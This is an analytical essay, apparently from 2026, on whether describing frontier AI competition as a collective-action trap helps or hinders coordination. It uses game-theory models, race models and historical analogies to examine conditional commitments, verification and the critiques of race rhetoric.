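# Whether calling AI competition a collective-action trap helps or hinders coordination

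## What it means to call AI competition a collective-action trap

A handful of companies compete to build the most capable AI systems, known in the industry as frontier AI. Many of their employees say that the competition is moving faster than is safe and that it keeps any one company from slowing down alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of these companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short public statement that each company and each country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration", meaning the acceleration that may come when AI systems start to automate AI research. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without stopping development.

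A Financial Express columnist illustrated the pressure with an example in September 2026. If OpenAI gives its next model another six months of safety tests while Anthropic or Google continues at full speed, OpenAI could lose its technological lead. If all the American companies slow down together, they face the same worry about companies in other countries. So every company may prefer a cautious industry, but none wants to be the only cautious company.

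In a collective-action problem, each party does best by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. The economist Mancur Olson made the idea famous in 1965, when he argued that people who share an interest often fail to act on it because each can leave the work to the others. The *trap description* is the claim that AI competition is a collective-action problem that no party can escape by acting alone. People who accept this claim disagree about whether repeating it helps. Some think that saying it openly is the first step towards agreements that restrain everyone. Others think it makes racing look normal and gives an excuse to those who chose to race.

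### Two games with different ways out

The standard game-theory model for this kind of situation is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, tested it on two colleagues in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added the story of a prosecutor who offers each of two prisoners freedom for testifying against the other. Here the players are two AI developers, A and B. Each chooses between restraint (slowing or limiting development, as both would prefer) and defection (continuing to race). In the table, A's result comes first and B's second, and higher is better.

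| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 2 by holding back as well and 3 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is better for A in either case, so A races. B reasons the same way, and they end up with 1 each when they could have had 2 each. Only the order of the payoffs matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives that order as T > R > P > S: the temptation to defect alone (3), the reward for mutual restraint (2), the punishment for mutual defection (1), and the sucker's payoff for holding back alone (0).

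Each player needs to know only its own payoffs to see that racing is the better choice, so A does not have to guess what B will do. This makes it hard to talk the players out of racing. If they choose only once, learning that B would also prefer mutual restraint gives A no reason to hold back. Restraint requires either changing the payoffs, for example by penalising whoever races, or repeating the choice so that each side can respond to the other's last move. Flood and Dresher's colleagues played a hundred rounds in a row and did not simply defect throughout. John Nash, who commented on a draft of the report on the experiment, pointed out that this result did not affect the argument about a single round.

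The assurance game, or stag hunt, looks similar but works differently. The second name comes from a story in which two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010) ranks the outcomes for each player, from best to worst, as mutual cooperation, defecting alone, mutual defection, and cooperating alone. This swaps the 3s and the 2s in the table above. If B holds back, A does best to hold back too, and if B races, A does best to race, so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Neither player is tempted to cheat on mutual restraint, but they can still get stuck racing, because holding back is a bad idea for anyone who doubts that the other will.

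A mixed case may matter more for AI than either pure one, since companies and governments differ in what they want. In this case, A has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma and B has those of the assurance game. B would hold back if A did, but A races whatever B does. B knows this, so it races too, and they get 1 each. B can sincerely say that it would slow down if others did, but both will keep racing until A's payoffs change.

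A fact is common knowledge among some people when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. David Lewis analysed the idea in 1969, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* recounts that David Hume had argued much earlier that people cannot coordinate unless they know what behaviour to expect from one another. Suppose two chief executives, A and B, are both willing to hold back, and each has heard in confidence that the other is willing. If A cannot tell whether B has heard about A, A still has reason to fear that B will race as a precaution. A signed public statement removes that doubt. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge could be most of what is missing in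 an assurance game, but by itself it would do nothing in a one-round prisoner's dilemma.

### Three claims that sound alike

Talk of an AI race carries at least three different claims, and they lead to different advice.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). President Trump refused, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", the newsletter writer Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. This is race-to-win rhetoric, the claim that a firm or country must get to advanced AI first. Anyone who believes it should speed up, and should welcome a rival's slowdown without slowing down in return.

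Calling AI competition a collective-action trap is different from calling it inevitable. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei wrote in a January 2026 essay that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". He also argued there that substantially slowing the technology was untenable, because authoritarian countries would carry on if companies in the democracies stopped. If that is right, negotiating over speed has little point, and the sensible response is to prepare by building safeguards, passing laws on misuse and getting institutions ready.

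Calling AI competition a collective-action trap means accepting that competitors lose by falling behind and that none will stop alone. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote beside his signature on the July statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and concluded that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Someone who thinks the race is inevitable would accept the first quotation but see no use in the second. Someone who shares Gao's view will look for conditional commitments (promises to show restraint if named others do the same) and for verification, meaning ways to check that the others keep an agreement.

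One can accept that competition is harmful and still reject outright the idea that it is inevitable. Dave Karpf, a sharp critic of Amodei's proposals, does both in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He quotes Amodei's sentence about a commercially driven race to the bottom, answers "Yes, absolutely", and opens the next paragraph with "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable". He argues that regulation shapes what the market rewards, so a race among unregulated companies is a result of current law and could be otherwise.

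Most speakers don't separate the claims so neatly. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published that November, put all three into two consecutive sentences. He wrote that stopping or pausing is "both infeasible and undesirable", that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and yet that the industry has to "slow down enough to navigate it safely". These claims can be reconciled, since Amodei separates pacing from stopping and wants democratic countries to coordinate among themselves while they seek an understanding with China. But the sentences give readers who want to race two good reasons and readers who want restraint only one, and it is hard to predict which part a given audience will remember. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, in Alberto's account, took the September essay as an attempt "to curb China's AI development", so one intended audience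 for the call to coordinate had interpreted it as a plan to win.

The effects of calling AI competition a trap are hard to isolate when the same speech also includes talk of winning. If more racing follows, the talk of winning may be the cause.

### From race models to chief executives

People described AI competition as a trap before today's AI companies did. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, models *n* teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first, and its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team's enmity *e* toward its rivals ranges from 0, where it does not care who wins,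 to 1, where a rival's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se* to it. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the added risk balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), or at full safety when μ is at least *en*. With two teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 1, each team settles on *s* = 1/2 and the race ends in disaster half the time. With five teams, it ends in disaster 80% of the time. In the two-team case, each team's expected payoff is 1/4 but would be 1/2 if both took full precautions, so both end up worse off even though each has good reason to cut corners.

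Armstrong and his co-authors suggested that teams on better terms might agree to leave this equilibrium. They also found that the danger usually rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. That finding concerns knowledge of who is ahead, which a public admission that everyone is stuck need not reveal.

Ten years later the idea had moved into writing for a general audience. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) lists competitive pressure among four sources of catastrophe and uses the textbook name for the structure. In its military example, leaders might put the chance of losing control of superhuman AI weapons at 10 percent and the chance of losing a war without them at 99 percent. Those who see the war as a fight for survival may then accept the 10 percent risk. The paper presents cooperation as the way out but does not discuss whether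 describing the problem this way might make leaders readier to take the gamble.

By 2026 the people running the companies were describing AI competition as a trap themselves. A writer for Quartz noted that Amodei's January essay called the trillions of dollars at stake the "trap". Amodei signed the July statement, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. When his September essay appeared, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry should pace the frontier, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right", according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Unlike Armstrong's team and Hendrycks's, these men were describing a race they were part of.

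### Two claims that evidence can bear on

The disagreement about the trap description comes down to two claims about cause and effect.

The hopeful claim is that parties can coordinate only after someone publicly describes their competition as a collective-action trap. Parties who would hold back if others did cannot act on that willingness until they know the others share it. If the claim is right, agreements should tend to come after the parties acknowledge that none of them can stop alone, and willing parties who keep quiet should tend to keep racing. Limits agreed between rivals who never described their rivalry this way would be evidence against the claim.

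The opposing claim is that the description makes coordination less likely. Katja Grace, who had surveyed more than 550 AI researchers the summer before, argued in TIME in 2023 that for most people it may not matter much whether Meta beats Microsoft, while researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune might care a great deal. Talking about AI as an arms race, she wrote, "strengthens the narrative that they need to pursue their interests". If she is right, people who hear the competition described as a race should compete harder than people who hear the same facts described another way, and the description could even become truer because people act on it. Grace also thinks the arms-race picture is wrong about AI, since the winner of a careless race may be the AI itself, but whether a description is accurate is a separate question from whether it helps coordination.

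Both claims could be true if a few negotiators need the description and a large public draws the wrong lesson from it. Both could also be false. If developers have the payoffs in the table above, they will race whatever anyone says, and talk would do little to help or hinder coordination.

While Amodei called for pacing, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. On the hopeful view, a firm in a trap would act this way while it waits for the others to move. Karpf grants that Amodei's worry is probably genuine but concludes that it "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions". Because the companies' conduct fits either reading, the useful evidence is how people act after hearing the description, compared with how they would have acted without it.

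## The case that an accurate description makes agreement possible

Supporters of describing the trap openly argue that, as in a prisoner's dilemma, asking companies to be more responsible will not stop them racing. The rules have to change, and because nobody has authority over all the rival companies and countries, they have to agree on new rules themselves. They can do that only if they understand their own incentives, know that the others understand them too, and can say which terms they would accept.

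### Why appeals to conscience fail

The best-known version of the first step is in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968). Herdsmen share a pasture. Each one who adds an animal keeps nearly all the profit from it, while everyone shares the damage from overgrazing, so they all keep adding animals until they ruin the pasture. Hardin thought an appeal to conscience would backfire, because a herdsman who hears one suspects that the others will take him for a fool if he complies while they keep adding animals.

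Hardin compared the pasture with a bank, which a robber treats as a commons. Nobody relies on the robber's sense of responsibility to stop him. Hardin's general remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". One of his examples was taxes, which people grumble about but support because they know that voluntary taxes would reward whoever had the least conscience. The trap description can help people reach such an agreement, because they will vote to coerce themselves only if they can see that everyone, themselves included, would otherwise go on taking too much.

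Recognizing a collective-action problem does not solve it, though. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that members of a large group will not act on a shared interest without coercion or a separate incentive, "even when there is unanimous agreement" about the goal and how to reach it. This "selective" incentive must apply to each member individually and depend on whether that member contributes. Workers get the higher wage that a union wins whether or not they paid dues, so Olson thought that most unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership. His argument is a reason to doubt that 1,171 signatures will slow AI down, since agreement on a goal is not enough to make a large group act on it.

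But Olson made an exception for small groups, and there are few frontier AI developers. He wrote that a small group may well act voluntarily, though it usually does less than would be best for its members, and the larger members tend to contribute more than their share. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics, small groups can also use their own selective incentives. Five companies can notice when one of them stops contributing and shut it out of something it wants, such as shared security research, which five million workers can't do to one another.

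### What the hockey players wanted

In 1969, after Boston Bruins player Teddy Green suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick, Newsweek reported why players still skated without helmets. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1973), opens with their answers. Some players blamed vanity, some feared ridicule, and many believed that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One admitted that going without was foolish and said that he did it "because the other guys don't". If the league made them wear helmets, he added, "we'd all wear them and nobody would mind". Another player, Don Awrey, was so shaken by Green's injury that he promised to start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that he still didn't wear one.

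Popular versions of the story often include a vote. A columnist wrote in the Taipei Times (2005) that players skate bareheaded when left to themselves but almost always favour a helmet rule in secret ballots. Schelling's 1973 article contains no ballot, only the anonymous player's word for what his colleagues would accept, so it is thinner evidence than the popular version suggests. The columnist explains clearly why a player might skate bareheaded and still favour the rule. A bareheaded player may see and hear a little better, which helps his team against opponents in helmets. Once everyone skates bareheaded, no team has an advantage and every player runs a higher risk.

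The anonymous player already met most of the conditions in the hopeful argument. Unlike Awrey, who had only his own resolve, he knew what he preferred and why he didn't act on it, thought that most of the others felt the same, and could name a rule he would accept.

Schelling pointed out that a rule can also change how a cautious choice looks to others. A player who wears a helmet when others don't may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. AI companies have a similar problem with investors. A company that delays a model on its own may seem to be struggling, but investors learn nothing about any one company from a delay that the law imposes on everyone.

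The hockey players had a league that could make them wear helmets. Schelling separated situations like theirs, which need coercion, an enforceable contract or "some way to make everybody's choice conditional on everybody else's", from situations in which the better outcome holds by itself once people expect it. He wrote that communication may be enough in the second kind. A prisoner's dilemma is the first kind, so describing the trap can only start negotiations.

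Schelling gave an example in which accurate information makes things worse. Suppose an emergency sends drivers onto two unfamiliar roads and they split about evenly. One road is less congested than the other, but the total delay is lower than it would be if everyone knew the traffic. If a helicopter reports the quieter road, drivers will switch to it until both roads are equally bad. The drivers have no way to make a deal, so each can use the report only to choose their own route. An AI company that learns its rivals are being more careful than it thought might respond in the same way, by trying to get ahead. So people who defend the trap description need to pair it with a proposed agreement.

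### How a conditional commitment works

In the simplest offer, A promises to hold back if B does. Suppose the promise is binding and the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma: 2 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, and 3 and 0 if only one races. If both sign, both must hold back, and if either refuses, both are free to race. If B signs, A gets 2 by signing and 1 by refusing, and if B refuses, A gets 1 either way. So signing never leaves A worse off, and neither company has to hold back first. An unconditional promise would leave A with 0 if B raced.

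With more companies, it matters how many have to sign. Schelling used *k* for the smallest group whose members gain from restraint even if everyone outside the group carries on as before. Suppose there are five developers, and each one that holds back gives up 2.5 and adds 1 to the payoff of all five, itself included. If all five race, everyone gets 0. A developer that holds back alone ends up with −1.5, and two that hold back get −0.5 each. Three get 0.5 each, so *k* is 3. But the two that still race get 3 each, so every developer would rather be one of them. If the promise takes effect as soon as any three have signed, each developer has a reason to wait for three others to sign. If it takes effect only when all five have signed, nobody can gain by waiting, since everyone gets 2.5 if all five sign and 0 if any one refuses. However, this rule lets a single developer that does not want the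 deal block it.

Some problems can be solved only if everyone cooperates. Schelling's example was whaling, where whalers who hold back gain nothing if enough others hunt without limit. Whether AI is like this depends on how much harm a few unrestrained developers could do by themselves and how quickly they would overtake the rest.

Supporters of the trap description argue that a company cannot offer to hold back on the condition that its competitors do the same without describing the trap. The offer implies that the company is not holding back now, that it would prefer everyone to, and that it keeps racing because its competitors do. A company that claims its present pace is perfectly safe has no reason to make the offer, and one that thinks the race is inevitable would expect nobody to accept it.

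This argument seems right, but it supports less than some of the people who use it want. To make the offer, a company has to say that it *will* not slow down alone. It does not have to say that it *could* not, which is a larger claim and more convenient for the company. Nor does it need Leo Gao's language about a "deadly race". Two chief executives could exchange the same offer in a plainly worded letter, although a letter that nobody else saw would do little for C.

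The promise also has to be binding. If it only states intent, A can still get 3 by racing after both sign, instead of 2 by keeping its word. Business Standard reported that John Schulman wanted AI companies to start designing mechanisms for pacing voluntarily, before the US government becomes involved. Any mechanism they design will have to deal with this temptation to race.

### What a penalty has to do

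Let *G* be what a party gains by defecting, *F* the penalty if others catch it, and *p* the chance that they do. Holding back is the better choice when the expected penalty is greater than the gain:

*p* × *F* > *G*

In the prisoner's dilemma above, *G* is 1 whatever the other party does. If inspectors catch half of all violations and the penalty is 3, the expected penalty is 1.5. Racing while the other party holds back is then worth 1.5, compared with 2 for holding back too. Racing while the other party races is worth −0.5, compared with 0 for holding back. Holding back is therefore better in both cases. If inspectors catch only a quarter of violations, the expected penalty falls to 0.75 and racing is again the better choice, unless the penalty rises above 4.

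Better verification can therefore make up for a smaller penalty, and vice versa. An AI company cannot pay a penalty larger than what it has, while the value of winning might be enormous, so deterrence depends mostly on *p*. One way to raise *p* would be an embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access to a company's systems and practices.

Inspectors can also penalise a company that keeps its word. If the chance of this mistake is *q*, the condition becomes (*p* − *q*) × *F* > *G*. With *p* at 0.5, *q* at 0.2 and a penalty of 3, the left side is 0.9, which does not exceed *G*, so the agreement fails. A limit on something inspectors can count would produce fewer such mistakes than a vague rule about "responsible" development.

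Most agreements release everyone once one party breaks out, so a company might face the penalty only if it races while the other holds back. With an expected penalty of 1.5, each company then gets 2 if both hold back, 1.5 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone, which makes this an assurance game. The penalty has changed a game in which talking achieves nothing into one where each company mainly needs to know that the other is willing to hold back. Getting the penalty adopted still required someone to explain the original game.

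### Trust between AI companies

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied this reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written while all three worked at OpenAI. They define cooperation as keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety and related work, so companies that cooperate can still compete on everything else.

On their account, a company should cooperate when that has the higher expected value, given how likely it thinks the others are to cooperate. Let *t* be A's confidence that B will hold back. With the original payoffs, holding back is worth 2*t* to A and racing is worth 3*t* + (1 − *t*), or 2*t* + 1, so racing is better by 1 however much A trusts B. In the assurance game that the penalty created, racing is worth only 1.5*t* + (1 − *t*), so A should hold back if *t* is above two-thirds.

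Askell and her co-authors list five factors that make cooperation likelier, and each corresponds to a number in this calculation. High trust is a high *t*. Shared upside raises the value of mutual restraint above 2, and low exposure raises the value of holding back alone above 0. Low advantage reduces the value of racing alone below 1.5, and shared downside reduces the value of mutual racing below 1. If customers pay extra for products they believe to be safe, for example, the company that holds back alone might get 0.5 instead of 0. The trust that A needs then falls from two-thirds to one-half. Convincing A that mutual racing would be worth only 0.5 to it has the same effect, without any change in the law. A decides based on how good or bad it believes each outcome to be, so accurate information about the danger can change its decision.

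Askell and colleagues recommend publicly spreading accurate beliefs about the risks and about what other parties think, because cooperation may never start if the parties do not know that they share a concern. They mention the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose many signatories committed to avoiding an arms race. They also want to correct exaggerated beliefs about how much companies' interests conflict. They advise against "unnecessarily adversarial rhetoric about AI development, lest it become self-fulfilling". Trust can spiral up or down, since a company that sees a rival's trust in it fall should trust that rival less.

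Following both pieces of advice is harder than following either one alone. An accurate account of competitive pressure includes the fact that companies under pressure may cut corners, and a company that hears this has less reason to trust its rivals. Askell and her co-authors faced this problem in their paper. They treated companies as if profit were their only motive, though they did not find this plausible, and warned readers that the assumption can be self-fulfilling. Both pieces of advice are easiest to combine if a speaker describes the incentives and also reports who would accept a limit. Askell and her co-authors were also unsure in 2019 whether an AI race would become a collective-action problem and how severe it would be, and an accurate description would have to include that uncertainty.

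They also cite OpenAI's 2018 pledge that if a safety-conscious project with the right values came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". The pledge resembles a conditional commitment, but it names no rival and doesn't require anyone else to hold back. No other company could have accepted it, or known for certain when it had come into force.

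### Blaming one company

Defenders of the trap description often add that blaming a single company achieves little, because another will take its place. If critics shamed one developer into leaving the market, its engineers, customers and computing contracts would mostly go to competitors with the same incentives. The race model of Armstrong and his co-authors gives a rough measure of the effect. When one team leaves the five-team race, each of the other four chooses a safety level of 1/4, so the chance of disaster drops from 80% to 75%. If a newcomer replaces that team, the chance returns to 80%.

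A drop of five points is still worth having, and the replacement argument assumes that companies are more alike than they probably are. Askell and her co-authors expect cooperation to be harder when the leaders are close together. They also cite work on endless research races, in which a front-runner with a long lead has less reason to trade safety for speed. Shaming a careful leader into slowing down could therefore make a race more dangerous, while the same pressure on a reckless company close behind could make it safer. They also list public praise and criticism among the incentives for raising safety standards. The replacement argument does rule out the hope that the race would end if one company behaved better.

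### Who punishes the cheats

The most serious theoretical objection to this argument is that enforcing a rule is also a collective-action problem. The punisher bears the burden of punishing a free rider, while everyone benefits from the better behaviour that follows. Price et al. (2002) conclude that "the provision of punishment is itself a public good", so each individual does best by leaving it to others. Economists and anthropologists call this the second-order free-rider problem. It lowers the expected penalty in the inequality above. If inspectors catch half of all violations but the other parties act on only half of those, the expected penalty falls from 1.5 to 0.75, and racing is again the better choice.

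The sociologist Douglas Heckathorn's *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem* (1989) found that cooperation in enforcing a rule is surprisingly robust compared with cooperation in obeying it. Askell and her co-authors quote his distinction between a person's inclinations, which concern his own behaviour, and his regulatory interests, which concern everyone else's. The bareheaded hockey player had an inclination to go without a helmet and a regulatory interest in a rule. Heckathorn concluded that hypocrisy may play a crucial part while collective action is getting started, since people can support a rule before they follow it. When chief executives call for limits while they race, critics such as Dave Karpf take the contradiction as a sign that commercial ambition comes first. The critics may be right about the motive, but on Heckathorn's account such an executive could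 still help to bring about a rule, provided he really works for it.

Field evidence also suggests that people do punish those who don't cooperate. Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist, notes that Olson's argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis", but fieldwork does not support it as a general law. People in many places organise themselves to manage shared resources, and in the arrangements that last for generations they put effort into monitoring and penalising one another. Mathew (2017), in *How the Second-Order Free Rider Problem Is Solved in a Small-Scale Society*, studied the Turkana of Kenya, among whom informal punishment keeps men taking part in dangerous warfare against other groups. When she gave people short hypothetical cases, they wanted to punish both those who failed to punish and those who punished irresponsibly. This evidence is limited because the cases were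 hypothetical and the Turkana know each other's conduct far better than AI companies do. Researchers have also suggested rewarding those who enforce a rule instead of punishing those who don't, as in *Cooperation in social dilemmas*.

Even when people are willing to punish, they do not always do it well. *On Perverse and Second-Order Punishment in Public Goods Experiments with Decentralized Sanctioning* (Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman, 2004) reports that letting individuals fine each other raises contributions to a common pot but usually brings little or no net gain. The fines are costly, and some hit the people who contributed most. Rival companies would have an extra reason to punish the wrong party, since even a false accusation of cheating can hurt a competitor.

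A standing body that inspects and punishes avoids some of this, because the parties decide once to create and fund it and need not decide again after each violation whether to act. Askell and her co-authors compare two industry schemes in the United States: the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, and Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme. Observers generally consider the nuclear body more successful, likely in part because it has an agreement with the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can impose real sanctions. A government regulator would also reduce the danger of companies using an agreement for their own benefit. Schelling noted that the people who escape a collective-action problem may be conspirators organising a monopoly. According to Business Standard, some of the July signatories warned against a system that would favour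 a few large AI companies over smaller ones.

No regulator stands above the United States and China, so if one broke an agreement between them, the obvious penalty would be for the other to start racing again. That penalty has no second-order problem, because the injured side gets 1 by racing and only 0 by holding back alone. With the payoffs used here, a cheat gains 1 in the first round and loses 1 in every later round, so cheating leaves it worse off overall if each side notices quickly and many rounds remain. Askell and her co-authors point out that very rapid AI progress could make the contest more like a single round. The threat to resume racing would then come too late to deter anyone.

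## The case that the description excuses racing

The hopeful argument assumes that whoever describes the trap also proposes terms for escaping it. Most people who hear that AI companies are stuck in a race never see any terms. They are engineers, investors, legislators and voters, who then go back to work, buy shares or decide how to vote. Critics think the description makes these people readier to race, or to let others race. This could happen in four ways, any of which could be real even if the others are not.

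Most of the critics were writing about race-to-win rhetoric, not the trap description. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, 2018) worried about rhetoric that treats AI as a contest for strategic advantage. They treated this narrative and an actual race as separate sources of risks such as cutting corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict, and looked for ways of talking about AI that might encourage collaboration instead. Someone who says nobody wants this race is already talking about it differently from the rhetoric they criticized. So each part of the criticism needs checking before anyone applies it to people like Leo Gao, who describe the race because they want to slow it down.

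### Expecting everyone else to race

A well-enforced penalty produces an assurance game. Each company gets 2 if both hold back and 1.5 if it races while the other holds back. Company A should hold back if it is more than two-thirds sure that B will.

If A puts that chance at 75%, holding back is worth 1.5 and racing is worth 1.375, so A holds back. Then A's chief executive reads an interview in which everyone agrees that no company will slow down alone, and lowers the estimate to 60%. Holding back is now worth 1.2 and racing 1.3, so A races, although the technology and the payoffs have not changed. If B's chief executive read the same interview, and knows that A's did, B has a reason to lower its own estimate too. A public statement can create common knowledge of pessimism as easily as common knowledge of willingness to hold back.

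Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, described a loop of this kind between the United States and China. If Chinese leaders accept the American companies' claim that the loser faces permanent subjugation, they should try either to catch up or to stop everyone, for example by disrupting the production of advanced chips. Both responses would confirm American fears and justify more racing. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, use the word "hyperstition" for a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. They compare the result to a security dilemma, in which one state arms to defend itself, a rival sees a threat and arms as well, and both end up less safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that China may feel compelled to race if the narrative takes hold, even if it is not racing now.

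There is some evidence that Americans expected China to race when it was doing something else. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks). Beijing has also not made a concerted move to centralise computing power, which a serious state project to build AGI would need. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan began by declaring a race for "global dominance", and a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

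That is one remark at one meeting. At the time, Washington was also restricting China's access to advanced chips, which would have pushed Beijing towards self-reliance whatever anyone said about a race. Werner herself lists a $47.5 billion Chinese semiconductor fund among the responses to American restrictions. We cannot separate the effect of the talk from the effect of the chip controls in this history.

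Race-to-win rhetoric can also change how much people think winning is worth. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* applied a race model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins. In that model, the remark amounts to setting the winner's advantage at its maximum, which leaves the least room for a rational agreement. In the example above, if A comes to believe that racing alone is worth 2.5, it will race however much it trusts B, and the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

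The trap description does not inflate the prize in this way, and it reassures a rival that its opponent would prefer to stop. Speakers who make both claims lose some of that benefit. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, complained that Amodei called for a slowdown in an essay that also treated a Chinese lead as a grave danger, with an argument "more asserted than demonstrated".

Pessimism about collective-action traps does carry over to discussions of the AI race. Financial Express' *AI's safety reckoning* (2026), an editorial on Amodei's call, starts from the ordinary trap description and ends by saying that the race "may be impossible to stop". The AI researcher David Krueger told Canadian parliamentarians, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca, that the companies' chief executives want something to intervene and defuse the race but generally do not believe this is possible.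 If he is right, the people who would have to trust one another have already given up. But he did not say that hearing about a trap had made them pessimistic, and the Financial Express editorial used its pessimism to argue for mandatory testing and disclosure.

Expectations about the other player make no difference in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, so critics who say that gloomy talk causes racing have to accept that the parties would hold back if they trusted one another. If so, a credible public statement of willingness to hold back should help. Experimenters can test which kind of statement has more effect by giving the same game different names and seeing how people play it.

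### Racing as common sense

A person can be sure that everyone else will race and still think it wrong to join in. A descriptive norm, a belief about what most people do, can weaken that reluctance. An engineer who hears every week that all the serious companies are racing may stop seeing racing as a decision that needs defending.

Jacob Coxon, who had spent about three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026), by the civic movement Eumans in Eunews, recounts his resignation. Coxon told TIME that colleagues shared his worries but had come to accept the race as a given. Their view is much closer to the trap description than to race-to-win rhetoric, so the criticism applies directly to the trap description here.

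Calling AI competition a collective-action trap may excuse racing even more than race-to-win rhetoric does. Someone who says that America must win has to argue that winning is worth the risk, and opponents can dispute that. But if a company's representative says that the race is terrible and that the company cannot leave it, they have already conceded most of what a critic would say, and the company carries on as before.

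The vocabulary of game theory may make this worse. Textbooks call the player who defects in a prisoner's dilemma rational, and call the result of holding back alone the sucker's payoff. These are technical terms, but an executive who has to explain a delay to investors will not want to look like the sucker. The wording also tends to get stronger as other people repeat it. The July statement described the companies as "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that the signatories acknowledged that "no individual lab can afford" to do so, which is a stronger claim than the one they signed.

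Grace (2026) describes a related problem in *AI as a Trojan horse race*. She argues that AI is not clearly an arms race, meaning that going fast is not clearly good even for the people doing it. Listeners object that the companies are going fast and say they are racing, so it must be a race. She compares herself to someone pointing at a group of champions playing chess and insisting that this is not a chess tournament. Her listeners treat the companies' behaviour as proof of their incentives, then use those incentives to explain the behaviour. This circular reasoning lets them avoid checking whether slowing down would hurt a company as much as the company thinks.

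Race-to-win rhetoric offers a similar excuse, in which slowing down looks disloyal as well as foolish. Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, leads the Cambridge project behind the essays in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026). She argues that in a race with no visible finish line, the only rule is "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*). Arbel and Tokson cite the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, who said that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" between people and AI. They point out that governments weigh costs against benefits when they regulate drugs, cars and coal-fired power plants, and that talk of a race lets officials skip this step for AI.

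Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, gives the name "Regulation Sacrifice" to the resulting policy, which rests on the belief that a country becomes safer by removing safety rules so that it can dominate AI. He rejects three assumptions behind it: that a lead lasts, that rules slow innovation, and that the extra speed helps national security more than the oversight it replaces. He disputes the first by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. He thinks the belief persists because it suits companies that want freedom from oversight and politicians who want a simple story.

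People who call AI competition a trap usually want the opposite of the Regulation Sacrifice, since they see a binding rule on everyone as the way out. But both sides assume that whoever slows down alone will lose to China, and a lobbyist can use that premise against a national safety law as easily as a diplomat can use it for a treaty. Amodei argues for regulating every American frontier company, and he also says, in Eunews's summary, that companies in democratic countries cannot slow down by more than America's lead over China.

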